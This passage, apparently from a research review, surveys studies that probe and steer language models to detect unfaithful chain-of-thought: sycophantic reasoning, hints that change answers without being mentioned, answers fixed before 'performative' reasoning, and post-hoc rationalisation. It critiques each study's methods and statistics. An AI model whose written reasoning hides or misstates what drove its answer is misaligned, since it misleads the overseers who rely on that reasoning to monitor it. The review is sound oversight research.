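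Duszenko trained linear probes at the ends of sentences to distinguish sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was between 74% and 85% across four models. The best layers were 28 of 32 in a Llama-based model, 21 of 28 in two Qwen-based models, and 34 of 36 in Falcon-H1R-7B, which combines transformer and Mamba layers. Duszenko searched only the last quarter of each network, so these results don't show that late layers work better than early ones. Layer 21 is at the lower edge of the range searched in the Qwen-based models, so an earlier layer might work better. The Falcon results are also inconsistent: the main results give 79% accuracy at layer 34, but the discussion gives exactly 50% at layers 21, 27 and 34 and reports a signal only at layer 15.

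The accuracies also call for caution. Duszenko found 1,462 sycophantic anchors in a set with only 101 sycophantic responses. If most came from those responses, each response would contain around 14, and the share of correct answers would have to recover repeatedly for so many sentences to each lower it by 50 points. Duszenko describes stratified cross-validation but no rule for keeping sentences from one response together, so similar sentences may have appeared in both training and test data. Compared with a classifier that used only word frequencies, the activation probe did much better for the Llama-based model (92% against 77%) but worse for Falcon (67% against 76%).

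Position in the text is more informative than layer. In the Llama-based model, anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the reasoning. Probes had a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68% at the last token of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt does not determine it.

Much of the apparent conflict between Duszenko's results at the end of the prompt and Mirtaheri and Belkin's success before the reasoning comes from the choice of metric. If a probe's outputs are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 61% to 74%, which overlaps with Duszenko's range. Duszenko also had far fewer conversations to train on, which would tend to lower the accuracy. Both sets of results indicate that the prompt contains some information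 about what the model will do. The increase during the reasoning suggests that the outcome is not yet fixed when the reasoning starts, at least in Duszenko's conversations.

### Steering models to mention the hint

The studies described so far only read activations. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) also changed them, in models trained to write out long reasoning. It reports that linear directions in "middle-to-late layers" partly encode faithfulness, and that steering along such directions recovered up to 46% of monitorability with side effects below 5%. Directions made from synthetic text worked about as well as those made from the model's own responses.

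Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, explain that this recovery rate counts only the traces that were unfaithful before steering. In their own follow-up, they tested Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B with four types of hint, each pointing to a wrong option, and counted a trace as faithful if GPT-5-nano found that it mentioned the hint. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, steering Gemma-3 12B made about 21% of all traces start mentioning the hint and about 14% stop. The recovery rate was about 40% of the traces that had not mentioned the hint before steering, which were around 53% of the total, but the overall rate of mentions rose by just 7 percentage points. The result from Occhipinti and colleagues probably doesn't have the same problem, because they report changes in the wrong direction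 separately as side effects and found few of them.

Steering worked much better on MMLU, where Gemma-3 12B's rate of mentioning the hint rose from 62% to 89%. Steering had little reliable effect on the two smaller models. Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether steering made the hint more influential. On MMLU, the model chose the hinted option about as often as before (35%, up from 32%), but the share of those choices made without mentioning the hint fell from 31% to 5%.

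The follow-up gives no support to any particular depth. Nguyen and colleagues steered each combination of model, dataset and hint at the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC on the test data. For the four hints on GPQA, this method selected the following layers:

| Model | Stanford professor | XML metadata | Grader | Unethical tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 3 | 32 | 33 | 15 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 9 | 24 | 25 | 4 |
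| Gemma-3 12B | 15 | 12 | 7 | 41 |

For Gemma-3 12B, the AUROCs at these layers were between 0.61 and 0.66. With about 137 test items and roughly equal classes, the highest AUROC among 48 independent layers with no signal would average about 0.61, so the selected layers could be mostly noise. Nguyen and colleagues call the criterion weak and note that their design can't separate the effect of the layer from that of the hint or dataset. Steering at layer 41 produced the largest gain on GPQA, 18 percentage points for the unethical tip. But directions built from the other three hints, applied at layers 7 to 15, had broadly similar effects on the same prompts. They never tested the same direction at more than one layer.

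### Hints that act through the reasoning

Most of this work treats an unmentioned hint that affects the answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes this, arguing that any chain of thought must leave things out and that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. The Alignment Forum post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that sentences in a chain of thought generally have a function, and that a model may omit the hint because mentioning it would not help.

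Zaman and Srivastava tested the argument with causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate step and a part that does not. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with a hint and $c_h$ the reasoning written in response. If $p_h$ is the probability that the model then gives to the hinted option, the direct and indirect effects are

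$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) is measured by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning from the run without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is measured by removing the hint but pasting in the reasoning it produced.

With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect, which passes through the reasoning, was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two datasets, while the direct effect was significantly larger for Gemma-3-4B on two. Metadata hints, which state the answer outright, mostly acted directly. When black squares marked the correct options in the worked examples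 and the suggested option, the effect passed mainly through the reasoning. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative, so the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted option less likely.

These results show that the reasoning text can change the answer, but not that it did so in the original run. Suppose a model settles on B as soon as it reads the hint, then writes a persuasive argument for B. If a researcher removes the hint from the question and pastes this argument after it, the model will probably answer B, and the indirect effect will be positive. But in the original run, the model might have answered B whatever it wrote. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, by Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, likewise finds that reasoning can steer a model's prediction without being faithful.

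For their other main argument, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses that followed the hint would mention it. For Gemma-3-4B with the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$. They take the steady increase as evidence that responses omitting the hint are incomplete explanations rather than unfaithful ones. But this measure rises with $k$ whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 0.89. Their better evidence is that the curve stayed nearly flat for metadata and black-square hints in the small models, which shows that these models rarely mention some hints even in many samples.

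Zaman and Srivastava also examined the output of each attention layer in Llama-3.2-3B, using reasoning that never mentioned the hint's words. They used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. Hint words such as "professor" scored highly at points including step numbers, the word "answer" and transitions such as "however", with two peaks between layers 20 and 25 of the model's 28. This may bear on the dip that Mirtaheri and Belkin found in the middle of Qwen's reasoning, because probes at fixed fractions of the text would mostly miss brief returns to the hint. The evidence is selective, though, because Zaman and Srivastava looked only at places where a hint word already ranked among the top five at some layer.

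The objection doesn't affect Mirtaheri and Belkin's recovery of the hinted option, which isn't a claim about faithfulness. Their detection results also hold if we read them as evidence that the hint influenced the answer. They label a response as motivated because adding the hint changed the answer, whether or not it did so through the reasoning. But a changed answer and a text that omits the hint don't show that the model chose its answer first and justified it afterwards. Their motivated class probably mixes cases where the reasoning led to the hinted answer with cases where it only justified that answer, and no probe result so far separates the two.

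The steering results are more open to question because Nguyen and colleagues define faithfulness as mentioning the hint. They acknowledge that mentioning it doesn't show that the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. A steered model could mention a hint that didn't affect its answer, or mention one that did and still write steps that played no part in producing the answer.

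Duszenko's anchors fit the objection well because they are sentences that change the conclusion of the reasoning. The type of model may matter too. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that models distilled from a stronger reasoning model rely heavily on their chain of thought for analytical and commonsense questions, while instruction-tuned and other reasoning models often use it post hoc. Three of Duszenko's four models are distilled, and none of Mirtaheri and Belkin's is distilled in the same way, so the reasoning may have contributed more to the answers in Duszenko's experiments.

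Metadata hints are the most promising place to look for post-hoc rationalisation in the strict sense, because their effect mostly bypasses the reasoning text. Mirtaheri and Belkin used such hints, but they averaged their depth profile over all three hint types, so it can't show whether hints that bypass the reasoning have a different profile from those that act through it.

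## Probes that read the answer before the reasoning is written

Even without a hint, a model may settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox and colleagues looked for this in five instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5B, 3B and 7B), on four yes/no tasks. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a few premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport, such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up", is plausible.

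They trained difference-of-means probes at the last token before the reasoning to predict the answer that the model would give afterwards. AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were all five models on logical deduction and the smallest Qwen model on sports. Cox and colleagues also measured how much reasoning improved accuracy, and how often a correct answer changed when they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In this table, the gain is an average over the five models and the other columns give the range:

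| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | AUROC before reasoning | Answers that changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% |
| Sports | +9.4 points | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% |

The probes must be picking up something about the model's own judgement, including its mistakes, and not just the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67% of the anachronism questions after reasoning, yet the probe predicted the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.988. If yes and no were correct equally often, a probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUROC between about 0.67 and 0.80, depending on how the model's errors were distributed.

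Cox and colleagues suggest that the models solve logical deduction problems while writing, which leaves less for a probe to find beforehand. The results fit this explanation only loosely. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the probes did much better. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest.

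The ellipsis test results also differ from the probe results in places. On logical deduction, none of the 50 sampled answers changed for Qwen 2.5 1.5B or 3B, although the probes' AUROCs were only 0.71 and 0.69. These models may compute the answer directly from the question at a later token, after the words "So the best answer is:". So even if a probe can't find an answer before the reasoning, the answer may not come from the reasoning. Gemma 2 9B had the opposite mismatch on sports, with an AUROC of 0.956 even though 52% of its correct answers changed without the reasoning. Some of those changes may be due to the odd format, since the same model got 78% of sports questions right when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

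Each of these AUROCs comes from the best layer for that model and task, so none of them shows where in the network the information lies.

### Steering along the probe's direction

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the residual stream at every token the model generated,

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, w^{(\ell)}$$

where $w^{(\ell)}$ is the probe's direction at its best layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign. They started from questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed along random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w^{(\ell)}$.

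In every combination, the probe's direction changed answers more often than the random vectors did. Random vectors also changed a fair number of answers, levelling off near 50%, the rate guessing would produce on yes/no questions. The contrast was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B because random vectors had less effect on these larger models. Most of the experiments ended early because strong steering made many responses impossible to parse.

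Steered models reached the wrong answer in two characteristic ways. In *confabulation*, the model generates a false claim that supports the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the answer contradicts them. One steered model repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then answered that the sentence "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

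Cox and colleagues use these patterns to argue against two other explanations of the steering result. A model whose reasoning had broken down would be unlikely to produce the particular false premise that its answer needs. And if steering acted only by changing the written reasoning, the reasoning should support the new answer, which it doesn't in cases of non-entailment. However, when a GPT-5-mini judge classified a random sample of 200 steered responses, the most common outcome was "hallucination" (54%), in which the premises were false and the answer didn't follow from them. Confabulation made up 24% and non-entailment 20%. Hallucination became more common as steering got stronger, so damage to the model probably accounts for a good part of the changed answers.

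Confabulation is also weaker evidence of rationalisation than it looks, because steering might change what the model represents about Messi, and the model might then reason faithfully from that false premise. Non-entailment may have a simpler cause. The steering was still active when the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed that answer directly towards "yes" or "no". Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest switching the steering off before the final answer.

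They interpret the direction as a general concept whose activation determines the answer. The logit lens decoded the anachronism probes into words such as "impossible". A model that represents a sentence as impossible before it writes anything is likely to answer accordingly, but representing that concept is different from storing the answer.

GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, gave different results. Only the anachronism probes exceeded 0.9, and even on anachronisms, steering along the probe direction changed the model's answers hardly more often than steering with random vectors. A probe could therefore decode the answers to the anachronism questions very well from a direction that had little effect on them. Cox and colleagues speculate that the model's answers depend more on the written reasoning.

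### Arithmetic that models work out as they write

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) found much less evidence of early answers. The models were given short systems of equations with single-digit values, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed them how to copy the equations, work out B = 5, substitute it, and finish with A = 6. The models solved nearly all of these problems.

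Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every token, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No calculation appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising results such as 2 + 3 = 5. They took the highest accuracy at any layer and any token in the prompt. Taking the maximum would tend to exaggerate how well probes can read the answer before the reasoning is written, which makes a low result more convincing.

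For the two-step problem above, they tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the reasoning began, the best probes recovered the final answer A in 18% to 26% of problems, compared with at least 93% once the model was writing. For five of the nine models, early accuracy was exactly 17.8%, which suggests their probes did no better than always guessing the most common digit. The intermediate value B requires only one addition, and probes recovered it early in 29% to 67% of problems. Models therefore seem to do some of the easy arithmetic while reading the question.

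Probes never recovered the value of an irrelevant variable in more than 44% of problems, even late in the response. The worked examples contained enough information to identify this variable as unnecessary. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the models don't calculate its value, although the value could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

Next, Kudo and colleagues copied activations from a run on a different problem into the model, one equation and four layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to that of the other problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying activations from the written reasoning often changed the final answer, while copying them from the question had little effect at any depth. The most recent equation containing the needed value had the strongest influence. But the text of the reasoning was kept fixed, so by the last step "A = 1 + 5" had already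 been written and the model didn't need to return to the question. The experiment shows that the final answer depends on the written steps, but it doesn't test whether an earlier internal answer shaped those steps, which Kudo and colleagues say is outside their scope.

They attribute the difference from Cox and colleagues to the tasks. A model can judge a sports sentence from memorised facts, but it has to add two numbers before it can add a third to the result. Logical deduction also takes several steps, and the probes did poorly there too. This explanation seems broadly right, but the tasks differ in other ways. A yes/no probe can succeed by detecting a broad concept such as implausibility, while an arithmetic probe has to identify one of ten digits. The worked examples also taught the models to write out every value in a rigid format, and models that choose their own format might compute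 more before writing.

### Easy and hard questions in larger models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions within the same models. The models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, are much larger than those in most of this research. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

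The study used three methods to predict the model's eventual answer at each point in the reasoning. A probe predicted it from the activations up to that point. Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option. A monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer the model had indicated, or "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, well before the monitor could identify an answer. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. In one example, the probe gave a single option over 90% probability as soon as R1 had read a question about the term "New World Order". R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA, all three methods started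 much lower and improved together.

One measure of performative reasoning compares how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the response. The difference between the slopes was 0.417 for R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the datasets was weaker. A difference near zero doesn't mean that everything the probe can find is also in the text, because the slopes are also equal when the probe is more accurate than the monitor by a constant amount. The monitor's instructions also contribute to the MMLU result. It had to return "N/A" while the model was still going through the options in its text, so a model that properly reviewed every option before choosing would also look performative.

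Forced answering and early stopping are better evidence that the later text often adds little. Ending R1's reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

The attention probe used here learns which earlier tokens to weight most heavily and combines their activations. On MMLU with R1, it averaged 88% accuracy, compared with 32% for a linear probe that read one token at a time and 28% for an attention probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't carry its answer at every token, so the choice of token matters at least as much as the choice of layer.

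A possible reason is that the model assesses each option where it appears in the prompt. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, studied models from three families and found a direction that encodes whether an answer option is correct. It appears at the option's last few tokens and at the delimiter that follows. Steering along this direction made the models invent reasoning for whichever option the researchers had marked as correct. The paper found less post-hoc reasoning on mathematical questions that need several steps, in line with the arithmetic results. An attention probe could find these assessments by attending to the delimiters, while a probe on a single later token might miss them. However, a model could rate two options as plausible and use the reasoning to decide between them, so finding these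 assessments doesn't show that it has already chosen an answer.

Boppana and colleagues found that probes worked across a wide range of layers in both R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, so the exact best layer means little. In R1, probes began to work quite suddenly at layer 20 of 61 and kept working up to the last layer. The best layer was 32 on MMLU and 39 on GPQA. In GPT-OSS 120B, probes worked in roughly the last two thirds of the 36 layers and had some success in the first few. The best layer was 17 on MMLU and 16 on GPQA.

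Results across layers were noisier in smaller models trained to reason on R1's outputs. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, probes worked in the second half of the network. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, they did poorly at many layers, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that probe training was unstable. A layer may therefore contain the information even if the probe did poorly there.

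### The final answer or the next word

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) raise a more basic objection. Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that word. When that word is the final answer, a probe can decode it even if the model hasn't settled on it in any lasting sense.

To separate the two, they looked at tokens where the model was about to name a candidate that it would later reject. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate $M$ and another to predict the final answer $F$ from the same activations. Each accuracy needs its own baseline. With $K$ candidates, guessing $F$ succeeds $1/K$ of the time, but $M$ is never the correct answer, so a probe could reach $1/(K-1)$ just by excluding that one. The difference they report is

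$$\Delta = \left[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right]\right] - \left[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{K}\right]\right]$$

The main task was a set of artificial puzzles in which the model follows rules to pick one of several named candidates. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%. It identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, against a baseline of 18.6%, which makes $\Delta$ about 0.70. For Llama-3.1-8B, $\Delta$ was 0.575. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it. Accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

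They repeated the comparison at several depths in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers. Neither probe worked at layer 16. From layer 20 on, the probe for the next candidate was right more than 90% of the time, while the probe for the final answer stayed near its baseline at every layer they tested. A researcher who trained a probe only on moments when the next word was the answer could easily have concluded that the answer forms at layer 20.

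Han and colleagues themselves found that the objection doesn't hold everywhere. They ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, using an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. At layer 22, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The final answer was readable before the model had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%. The task, model and type of probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and an attempt to vary them separately failed because some probes didn't train properly.

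This makes the objection a poor explanation for the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU. Han and colleagues' probe failed to detect the answer to MMLU questions from the end of the prompt (26.6% accuracy, against 25% for guessing), but it read a single token, and single-token probes also did badly in *Reasoning Theater*. Upcoming words are an even worse explanation for the assessments at answer delimiters, because the next words there belong to the prompt and don't depend on whether the option is correct.

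The objection is stronger for some of Cox and colleagues' tasks than for others. They read the activations before the model has written anything. A response about sport can begin with a fact about the athlete, well before the verdict, but a response about social acceptability can give its verdict almost at once. One example opens by describing "telling on people" as generally commendable, so a probe could partly be detecting the tone of the upcoming first sentence. They could check this by comparing AUROC between responses that give the verdict early and those that give it late.

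The arithmetic results fit the objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes for B first passed 90% accuracy at the token immediately before the model wrote its value. The late rise in accuracy that Kudo and colleagues observed could therefore reflect the digit that the model was about to write. The close match between activations and text is weaker evidence of faithfulness as a result, since a model must represent any digit before writing it. This doesn't weaken their finding that probes fail to recover the final answer from the prompt.

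### Why an early answer can still be faithful

Even when a probe predicts the final answer rather than the next word, the model may not have decided yet. Suppose a model initially leans towards yes or no, properly re-examines every question, and reverses its leaning on one in twenty. If yes and no are equally common and the reversals go equally in both directions, a probe that reads the initial leaning perfectly will predict the final answer with an AUROC of 0.95. The high score shows only that the reasoning usually confirms the initial leaning.

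Some early answers do change. In another example from Boppana and colleagues, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% as R1 worked out what a line of Python would print. At the 38th step, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3 rather than Python 2, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. The probe's confidence started above 90% and never fell below it in 215 of 522 MMLU responses, so even by this loose standard, most answers were not settled from the start. Those 215 responses contained fewer than half as many reversals and second thoughts per step as the others. This is partly a selection effect, because the probe's confidence would probably have dropped below 90% at some point in any response where the model seriously reconsidered.

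In a more direct test, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 make small edits to a model's correct reasoning so that it implied the wrong answer, then let the model answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, this changed 52% to 78% of the answers, depending on the model. The models could answer without reasoning, but they often changed their answer when the edited reasoning implied a different one. On social acceptability, where the probes did equally well, only 10% to 38% of the answers changed. Two tasks with almost identical AUROCs can therefore differ greatly in how often edited reasoning changes the early answer.

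Even when an answer really is fixed early, the reasoning may or may not be faithful. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) defines temporal faithfulness as whether a model stops writing once its answer is recoverable. It separates this from whether the written premises entail the answer and whether the written steps caused it.

To measure temporal faithfulness, they force an answer after every step of the reasoning. If $F(x, y_{1:t})$ is the answer forced after step $t$ and $a^\star$ is the correct one, the model counts as committed from step

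$$c = \min\{t : F(x, y_{1:t}) = a^\star\}$$

This definition counts a lucky guess as a commitment. If a model made a new random guess among four options after each step, it would guess correctly at least once in four steps about 68% of the time. The definition also ignores whether the model would change its answer later, so steps after $c$ may include checking that could have exposed a mistake.

Parekh and Goyal trained probes on two layers near the middle of each network to recognise steps after this point (layers 13 and 19 in a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, and 14 and 21 in a Qwen-based one with 7 billion). The probes' AUROC on new data was between 0.92 and 0.99. They then trained the models to avoid responses that the probe flagged. On programming problems, the share of flagged responses fell from 27% to 8%, and accuracy fell from 21.4% to 18.3% of 131 problems. Accuracy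 should have stayed the same if the steps that the probes detect had contributed nothing, but a difference of four problems is too small to show whether the models had lost something useful.

A probe for the final answer can't distinguish an explanation of how the model reached that answer from a rationalisation. In the sports task, a model may combine two facts as it reads the sentence about Mbappe, that he plays football and that "studs up" describes a football tackle, and have its answer before it writes a word. If it then writes down those two facts, it is describing how it reached the answer. If it had instead reacted to how familiar the sentence sounded, the same explanation would be a rationalisation. Telling these cases apart would also require probes for the premises and a test of whether changing the model's representation of those premises changes the early answer.

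## Instructed, hint-induced and naturally occurring rationalisation compared

Each of the probing experiments above used traces of one main origin, and they also differed in model, method and readout position. We therefore can't tell from their best layers whether the origin of a rationalisation affects where a probe finds it. Angdembay and colleagues kept the models, method and readout position the same. They generated instructed and hint-induced rationalisations with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and took the same models' naturally occurring cases from the human-labelled FaithCoT-Bench. They trained the same kind of linear probe on each set, at the token that ends the model's turn.

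### How the three sets were made

The instructed set uses maths problems from AQuA and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. For the faithful examples, the model solved problems step by step, and the researchers kept only the responses with correct answers. For the post-hoc examples, the prompt gave the correct answer and asked for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" that led to it. Both kinds of response come from the same pool of problems and end in correct answers.

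To build the hint-induced set, the researchers first gave the model the same kind of maths problem without a hint. They used correct responses as the faithful examples. When the model failed, they asked again and added "I think the answer is X, but I'm not sure", where X was the correct answer. They kept the new response if the model switched to X without referring to the hint. A filter for phrases such as "suggested answer" and "the user" rejected only three responses, so the models almost never acknowledged the hint. This gave 185 hint-induced and 428 faithful traces for Llama, and 70 hint-induced and 464 faithful traces for Qwen.

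A trace in this set is called "unfaithful" only because the answer changed and the text omits the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* regards this as incompleteness. One of Angdembay and colleagues' own results supports that objection. By the step-removal score, answers depended more on the written steps in hint-induced traces than in faithful ones. The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to solve the faithful problems without every step. The reasoning in a hint-induced trace helps support the answer, at least when the model rereads it without the hint.

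*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers naturally occurring cases in responses from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It uses 100 randomly sampled questions from each of AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and the biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Two annotators labelled every response independently, then discussed cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, cross-checked each other's labels, and discarded anything they couldn't resolve. Their final agreement was high (Cohen's kappa between 81 and 97, where 100 is perfect), but annotators who hadn't discussed the cases would probably agree less.

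The annotators looked for other kinds of unfaithfulness as well as rationalisation, and they attributed only 42% of the unfaithful responses to post-hoc reasoning. In another 58%, the steps skipped something essential, contradicted each other or had little to do with the answer. The line between faithful and unfaithful reasoning can also be hard to see in the published examples. In one, a model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. It explains that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concludes, correctly, that it never stood for a phrase. The annotators marked this as unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow from the etymology. The collection also leaves out some natural forms of unfaithfulness, such as the pairs of contradictory yes/no answers that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

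Angdembay and colleagues divided the labelled responses by whether the final answer was right:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |

The split was necessary because unfaithful responses are much more common among wrong answers. Whether an answer was wrong predicted the unfaithful label with an AUROC of 0.696, at least as well as any automatic faithfulness metric tested. Without the split, a probe could succeed by detecting wrong answers rather than unfaithfulness. Annotators were told that they were not judging correctness, and were asked to read the question, the reasoning and the final answer. But they may well have known which answers were right, and could have worked many of them out.

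The counts depend on the version of the data. The original paper reports 185 unfaithful responses with right answers, while the release that Angdembay and colleagues used has 107. Until July 2026, the release's documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups.

### The best layers in Llama-3.1-8B

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes did best at these depths:

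| Origin | Comparison | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Real solution or requested justification, both with right answers | 9 |
| Hint-induced | Unaided solution or unmentioned switch to the hint, both with right answers | 17 |
| Annotated | Honest or unfaithful error, both with wrong answers | 29 |

Angdembay and colleagues call this profile descriptive and warn that the peaks may be unstable under resampling. Unlike the other two rows, the annotated row compares honest mistakes with unfaithful ones, so the layer 29 result does not show where Llama distinguishes really deriving a right answer from justifying one. A closer match to the other rows would be the annotated responses with right answers, but with only 26 unfaithful ones for Llama, the probe's score there was not significant.

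Sample size alone makes the order of the peaks uncertain. If the 144 annotated errors for Llama divide about evenly into honest and unfaithful, the standard error of a single AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.048. It is about 0.025 for the hint-induced set and, again assuming an even split, about 0.038 for the 229 instructed traces. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to fall on the same traces, so comparisons between those layers are somewhat more precise than these figures suggest. Even so, an AUROC 0.02 or 0.03 higher than another layer's would not establish the location of the peak, particularly in the annotated set.

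Wang, He and colleagues offer a partial check on the late peak. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used a linear probe as a baseline on the same human labels. They fixed it at layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B in advance, following a rule from earlier work, and read the last token of the reasoning:

| Domain | Faithful | Unfaithful | AUROC at layer 9 |
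|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 273 | 81 | 0.748 |
| LogiQA (deduction) | 273 | 127 | 0.616 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 280 | 109 | 0.625 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 96 | 65 | 0.622 |

A probe can therefore predict the human labels fairly well at layer 9, where the instructed probes peaked. Wang and colleagues didn't try the probe at other layers, so it might score higher at layer 29. They also didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so part of the layer-9 score may come from detecting errors. Most of the responses were written by other models and only replayed through Llama. Still, it would be a mistake to conclude from the profile that information about annotated unfaithfulness appears only near the top of the network.

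Wang and colleagues' main method uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation at a given layer affects the words the model later produces. On AQuA, faithful and unfaithful responses followed similar paths through the layers and differed most near the middle layers, in the last fifth of the reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a different measure of faithfulness at each layer. Faithfulness often peaks in the middle-to-late layers in most of the models it tests, but in Llama-3.1-8B it varies a lot from one layer to the next, with no clear trend. These measures are too different from a probe to confirm or refute the three peaks, but neither reproduces a late peak in Llama.

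The hint-induced peak at layer 17 also lacks support from the closest comparable work. When Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to detect whether a hint had changed the answer, AUROC in their Llama model rose with depth instead of peaking in the middle. But they left the hint in the context and compared switched answers with answers the model would have given anyway, so the two profiles could differ for several reasons.

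### Detection within each set

The instructed construction gave a significant result in all seven models that Angdembay and colleagues tried. This table gives each probe's AUROC with nested selection, next to a baseline that uses only surface features of the text:

| Model | Traces | Probe | Surface features | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 248 | 0.786 | 0.665 | .005 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 277 | 0.772 | 0.545 | .005 |
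| Llama-3.1-8B | 229 | 0.757 | 0.639 | .005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 175 | 0.725 | 0.535 | .005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 243 | 0.702 | 0.548 | .020 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 251 | 0.675 | 0.534 | .005 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 distilled, 8B | 81 | 0.627 | 0.473 | .025 |

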